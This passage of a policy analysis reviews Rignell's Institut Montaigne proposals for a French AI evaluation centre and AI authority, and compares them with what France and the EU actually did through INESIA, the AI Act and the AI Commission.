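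The authority would mainly test the leading models, with help from researchers at public institutes. It would exchange results with the new AI safety institutes abroad and inform the French intelligence services about threats to national security. It would also coordinate French work on technical standards. The European standards bodies expected to do most of the standards work in 2024. Finally, the authority would help French AI companies comply with the AI Act through a sandbox, shared testing tools and a list of trusted private evaluators.

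Rignell suggests LNE as the host. Its legal status lets it work with the state, companies and universities, and it already had about 15 people who evaluated AI. The Centre would need at least 50 to 60 people: ten for the sandbox and 40 to 50 to test models for safety and security. Some could come from existing bodies. Rignell gives no total cost, but if each person cost €100,000 a year, 60 people would cost €6 million a year, half of LNE's €12 million budget. That would still have been far less than the £100 million a year the UK had promised its institute.

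This first step is the best part of the plan because it needed no new law, would have used an existing agreement, and would have been useful even if the Authority was never created.

### The French AI Authority

Parliament would later turn the Centre into an independent authority with the same three tasks and a fourth, regulation. The Authority would directly supervise general-purpose AI and help other regulators with AI built for one use. In 2023 Rignell had expected CNIL or another existing institution to become the regulator.

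Rignell wanted the Authority to be independent because governments have their own reasons to play down the risks. A state that wants to lead in AI may cut spending on tests if they slow its progress. France had such an interest because Mistral AI, one of the companies in the access agreement, is French. Independence would protect the Authority from a minister's orders, but a hostile government could still cut its budget. He suggests that fees for testing could eventually cover part of the cost, as they already did at LNE. Fees would make the Authority less dependent on the government but more dependent on the companies it tests.

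### The nuclear comparison

Rignell modeled such a body on France's nuclear safety system, which had a regulator, ASN, and a separate technical institute, IRSN. ASN's annual budget was €68 million and IRSN's was €288 million, about four times as much. He infers that most of the money in a good safety system goes to research and assessment.

The same paper shows that the ratio is misleading. Only €83.5 million of IRSN's budget paid for technical support to ASN, so the regulator's outside expertise cost about 1.2 times as much as the regulator itself. These figures still support spending heavily on technical staff, but not a four-to-one rule. Rignell also admits that the comparison with nuclear power is limited, because AI in France had no comparable dedicated infrastructure or direct industrial footprint. Inspectors can visit a reactor, but the most capable AI models belonged to companies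 abroad.

Another difference is that the nuclear system separated the experts from the regulator, while the French AI Authority would combine them. France soon combined them in nuclear safety too. The new body, ASNR (2025), announced that ASN and IRSN had merged on 1 January 2025, under a law of May 2024, into a single authority with more than 2,000 staff. According to a committee record from the Assemblée nationale, IRSN contributed 1,600 employees and ASN 500. Some members of parliament wanted more time, and an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale would have delayed the merger by a year and kept separate budgets of €75.2 million for ASN and €290 million for IRSN.

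The dispute over the merger also applies to AI. The CGT trade union's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN*, which opposes the merger, argues that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment behind it. An expert who knows what the regulator wants to decide may be pressured to agree. ASN expected the merger to improve decisions because each would draw on expertise supported by current research. For AI, ASN's argument is probably stronger at first, since few people can test advanced models and two bodies would compete to hire them. The Authority could reduce the pressure on its experts by publishing their findings before it decides.

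### Helping companies and policing them

A regulator that has spent months helping a company comply may find it awkward to punish that company later, but Rignell sees no conflict between the two roles. In his view, French authorities protect the public and make companies more competitive, and ASN both supervised the nuclear industry and supported it. He also insists on independence, but he mostly describes independence from the government.

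The conflict is serious because he wanted the Centre to favour French companies. Its help with compliance would give them "a financial and regulatory advantage" over large foreign companies, whose models the Centre would also test. OpenAI or Google could then reasonably doubt a bad result, and other countries' institutes might trust French findings less. The Authority would at least need separate teams for support and enforcement. Leaving the support to LNE would be safer still.

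### Overlap with other regulators

CNIL already dealt with AI that uses personal data, and the AI Act created an AI Office in the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models. Rignell says he wants a single place for scattered expertise, not "yet another public body". This is true of the Centre, which an existing institution would host, but less convincing for the Authority, a new regulator that would need its own law. He expects the Authority to share information with the AI Office but does not explain what a French supervisor would add to a European one, or which would prevail if they disagreed about a model.

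For AI built for particular uses, the government preferred to rely on existing regulators, so that companies would deal with the ones they already know. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an overview of the French plans, counts seventeen authorities, with CNIL responsible for 15 types of use, the consumer protection directorate for 14 and Arcom, the media regulator, for 7. In *L'entreprise 5.0*, the senators Michallet and Garnier (2026) found the arrangement too complex. It also needs a shared pool of technical experts to support the seventeen authorities. Rignell had a similar job in mind for his Authority, so his case for shared expertise is stronger than his case for a new regulator.

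### The cost to start-ups

Strict rules tend to favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. To counter this, Rignell proposes applying the heaviest duties only to the largest models and having the Centre pay French companies' compliance costs. Good technical standards would lower these costs further, and companies would have one place to go for advice.

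The limit on scope would spare most start-ups the duties that apply to the largest models. It would not help a small company that sells recruitment or medical software, because the high-risk rules apply to such products whatever the size of the model. That company would depend on the sandbox, where ten people were to help every AI company that asked. They could write guides and share testing tools but could not take many companies through the whole process, and the plan includes no budget for helping the rest.

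## How the press and policymakers responded, and what was carried out

The clearest public trace of Rignell's proposals is a written question in the French parliament. On 20 February 2024, Vincent Ledoux, a member of Emmanuel Macron's party, asked the economy ministry about its plans for regulating AI. He quoted a short Institut Montaigne article calling for a French authority that would assess risks, help companies and take part in global governance, and asked whether the government was interested in the idea. He did not name Rignell or the paper. The question passed to the digital ministry in April and lapsed on 11 June, after the dissolution of parliament ended Ledoux's term. The Assemblée nationale's record shows no answer.

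Press articles about the two papers are hard to find. ActuIA, a trade site on AI, covered the institute's online course for beginners in June 2021, almost two years before the first paper. Much of the French press is behind paywalls, so newspapers may still have covered Rignell's work. The main evidence of the papers' reception is therefore what officials wrote and did.

### The people Rignell consulted

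Rignell had good access to the government. Institut Montaigne thanks 37 people for their help with the 2023 paper, including Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI, and his deputy. It thanks 49 for the 2024 paper. Seven of them worked for the central government or CNIL, including an adviser to the president, the digital minister's chief of staff and, again, Avrin. Four worked for Google or Google DeepMind. Nobody on either list worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI.

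Avrin had previously run AI evaluation at LNE, the laboratory that Rignell proposed as host for the AI Evaluation Centre. The choice of LNE may have come from the officials he consulted rather than from Rignell himself. The papers state that the people consulted do not necessarily share the views expressed.

Anne Bouverot is the other important person on both lists. She chaired the Abeona foundation, whose co-founder, Tanya Perelmuter, had written with Rignell in 2021. In September 2023 the government appointed Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion co-chairs of its AI Commission, so she was already advising the government when the second paper came out. She now co-chairs the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique, a government advisory council, with Guillaume Poupard, whom Rignell also consulted in 2024.

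Igor Carron, co-chief executive of Rignell's later employer LightOn, is also on the 2024 list. LightOn was a French AI developer, the kind of company whose compliance costs the Centre would have paid, though nothing indicates that Carron asked for this.

### France against binding rules

In Recommendation 7, Rignell had asked France to secure strict duties for general-purpose AI. The government took the opposite position in November 2023, in the last weeks of the negotiations on the AI Act. With Germany and Italy, it circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which general-purpose systems are built. The three countries wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and wanted the law to regulate how the models were used.

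The government's main worry was that Europe would have no such models of its own. Earlier that year, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had told the Assemblée nationale that building generative AI in France and Europe was an "ardent obligation". Rignell consulted Barrot's chief of staff for the second paper, but he and the minister's office evidently did not agree.

The French position had critics at home. An opinion piece in Le Monde on 27 November 2023 warned that the models could set off a "tsunami" of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents. On 9 December, the EU institutions agreed on binding rules.

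Under the final AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

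The law is closer to Rignell's position than to that of the three governments, but it differs from his scheme. It gives these models their own duties instead of the high-risk ones, and it uses computing power rather than generality tests to presume which models need the strictest treatment. It also keeps codes, but in a different form. A developer can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies, but is still bound by the law if it does not sign.

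### The AI Commission's plan

In March 2024, Bouverot's French Artificial Intelligence Commission published *AI* (2024), which raises several of Rignell's concerns. The commission describes Europe as far behind the United States, wants to attract researchers, and devotes a section to giving France the capacity to evaluate AI systems. It argues that France could be a pioneer in evaluation if it organised its "evaluation and market surveillance network".

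Rignell had wanted an independent authority with its own staff rather than a network. He and the Commission differed more over strategy. The Commission wanted France to catch up across the field instead of specialising in safety, with public investment of €5 billion a year for five years, a €10 billion investment fund, a tax credit for training models and twice as much public money for AI research. Rignell's research proposals for France would have cost 3 or 4% of a single year's budget.

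Rignell and the French Artificial Intelligence Commission also assessed the dangers differently. Rignell counted extinction among the fears governments should take seriously. The Commission dismissed "horror scenarios" and said that current systems would not end humanity. It worried instead about stereotypes, leaks of confidential data, cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. The positions are compatible in principle, since Rignell was mostly concerned with later models, but they lead to different priorities. For example, building French models is itself a safety measure if the main danger is dependence on American companies.

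The Commission was the more ambitious of the two on international governance. It proposed that a coalition of like-minded countries start a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for audits. It also proposed an international fund of €500 million a year for AI in the public interest. It argued that parallels with climate and energy, like those Rignell had drawn, were insufficient because AI could not follow an earlier model.

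### What parliament wanted

On 14 February 2024, a month after Rignell's second paper, *Les défis de l’intelligence artificielle générative*, by members of parliament Pradal and Rambaud (2024), recommended turning CNIL into a "High Authority" for data protection and the control of generative AI. They reasoned that personal data matter at every stage, from training to use, and that CNIL already knew how to handle complaints and impose penalties.

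This is closer to what Rignell expected in 2023 than to the new authority he wanted by 2024. CNIL's weakness was its size, as its AI department had five people, a tenth of the minimum Rignell wanted for the AI Evaluation Centre. Pradal and Rambaud acknowledge that companies doubted whether CNIL had the means to supervise the sector, and ask for many more technical experts.

Some of their other ideas resemble Rignell's. They wanted the regulator to advise companies as well as police them, and they proposed an "Airbus" of generative AI, a European company with some public capital. They had begun work in May 2023, however, and their list of interviewees includes the chief executive of Mistral AI, Avrin and CNIL's head of AI, but nobody from Institut Montaigne. Rignell had also consulted Avrin and the CNIL official, which could explain some of the overlap.

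A second report came in November 2024 from OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) compare French strategy with those of nearly twenty other countries and judge it "en demi-teinte", or lukewarm, after a late start. They say the work on technical standards for the AI Act, which Rignell had counted on, has been neglected. On extreme risks, they are closer to the AI Commission. They consider general AI possible but not certain, and an existential threat therefore even less likely.

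### INESIA and the missing authority

On 31 January 2025, the government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It is the closest equivalent to the AI Evaluation Centre that Rignell proposed, and it came seven months after his deadline. Its tasks are to analyse risks to national security, support AI regulation and evaluate models' performance and reliability.

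INESIA brings together four existing bodies:

- LNE, the testing laboratory;
- Inria, the computer science research institute;
- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency;
- PEReN, a government team of digital experts that assists regulators.

Rignell had given the first three a role in his Centre. The choice was fairly obvious, because few other public bodies already had the skills. As he had suggested, the government created no new legal entity.

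INESIA's design did not follow Rignell's recommendations on staffing or independence. Institut Montaigne had asked for permanently funded posts, but INESIA relies on its members' staff and budgets. This makes it easier to set up, but each member can move its experts back to other work. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers INESIA together with a directorate of the economy ministry. That secretariat also oversees ANSSI, which Rignell had named as an example of the close attachment to government that his later Authority should avoid. The economy ministry's role adds to the conflict of interest he feared, because the ministry's job is to help French companies compete.

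INESIA has given France a place in the international network of AI safety institutes, and France has taken part in the network's joint tests. That fulfils one of Rignell's main aims. INESIA's tasks do not include helping companies with the AI Act.

France has not created the proposed French AI Authority. The final EU AI Act removed much of the authority's purpose by assigning supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office, and the French government plans to have seventeen authorities supervise other uses of AI.

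### The Paris summit and where the money went

In 2023, France agreed to host the next in a series of summits that the United Kingdom had started to discuss AI safety. A communication published by the Assemblée nationale called it the next "summit on AI safety". Rignell wrote that the host's first task would be to make global governance concrete. By the time world leaders met in Paris in February 2025, the event was called the AI Action Summit, and investment got much of the attention. It ended with a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

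Macron announced the €109 billion for France on the eve of the summit. Piquard reports in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés* that Macron compared it to Stargate, the American data centre programme, and that Mistral AI would build one of the French data centres. The sum is more than 500 times what Rignell wanted for French research on safe AI. It is private money, so it could not simply have gone to Rignell's projects, but the announcement shows that the president's attention was on infrastructure.

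Announced funding can also differ from actual spending. Valentin's 2026 parliamentary question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, contrasts the €109 billion with the findings of France's public audit office, which had examined the national AI strategy in November 2025. Parliament's interest has also shifted towards applications. In April 2026, OPECST held a hearing, *Où va l’IA ?* (2026), on which innovations would serve which uses.

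Public money for talent mostly went to AI in general rather than to AI safety. In May 2024 the government chose nine university clusters to share €360 million for AI research and training. In April 2025 it launched Choose France for Science, an appeal to foreign researchers backed by €100 million of public money. Like the climate appeal that Rignell had taken as his model, it responded to events in the United States, in this case cuts to science under Donald Trump. It covered several subjects, including AI, but did not focus on safety.

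### What happened to each proposal

| Proposal | By late 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call to safety researchers | Choose France for Science, open to many fields | Partial: similar method, different subject |
| 2. Great Challenge for safe general-purpose AI | No known equivalent; Mistral AI grew mainly on private money | None |
| 3. Research hub on human preferences | No known hub; nine general AI clusters | Weak |
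| 4. EU flagship or looser state aid for safe AI | No known safety flagship; large EU pledges for infrastructure | Weak |
| 5. Two European benchmarks | No known official pair; INESIA evaluates models | Weak |
| 6. Safety module as a condition of training funds | No known condition; the AI Act requires companies to give staff basic AI knowledge | Weak |
| 7. Strict duties for general-purpose AI | Binding EU duties, enforceable since August 2026; no treaty banning "non-aligned" AI | Partial |
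| 8. Mock audit | No known national exercise | None |
| 9. Regulatory sandbox | The AI Act requires member states to provide for one | Close in law |
| 10. Incident database | Compulsory reports of serious incidents under the AI Act; no known French database | Partial |
| AI Evaluation Centre | INESIA, without its own staff or a service for companies | Fairly close |
| French AI Authority | Seventeen authorities and the EU's AI Office | None |

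### Influence or coincidence

The proposals that came closest to being carried out were the least original. The draft AI Act already provided for sandboxes and for reports of some incidents when Rignell recommended them, as he says in the 2023 paper. France had already proposed that the Act include general-purpose AI. In these cases he was asking France to use, extend or defend measures the EU was working on, so the final law is not evidence that anyone followed his advice.

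INESIA is a better candidate, because France had no such body when Rignell called for one. But the UK, the US and Singapore had already announced theirs, and he cited them in arguing for a French institute. The AI Commission then asked for an evaluation network, and in May 2024 governments at a summit in Seoul agreed to link their institutes. France was about to host the next summit and would have looked odd without one. Institut Montaigne observed in its introduction to Rignell's July 2023 article *AI* that several countries already saw fears about AI as a chance to shape global governance. For these reasons, France would probably have created something like INESIA without him.

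His papers may still have affected its form or timing. Avrin and Bouverot knew the proposal and were well placed to pass it on. Proof that they did would require a government document that cites the paper or an official who credits it, but the only known official citation is Ledoux's unanswered question.

France acted least on the proposals that were most distinctively Rignell's. Few others were asking it for a €100 million project on safe general-purpose AI, a hub on human preferences or a safety module in every publicly funded AI course, and it adopted none of these in the form he proposed. If the papers had strongly influenced policy, at least one of these proposals should have had a visible effect.
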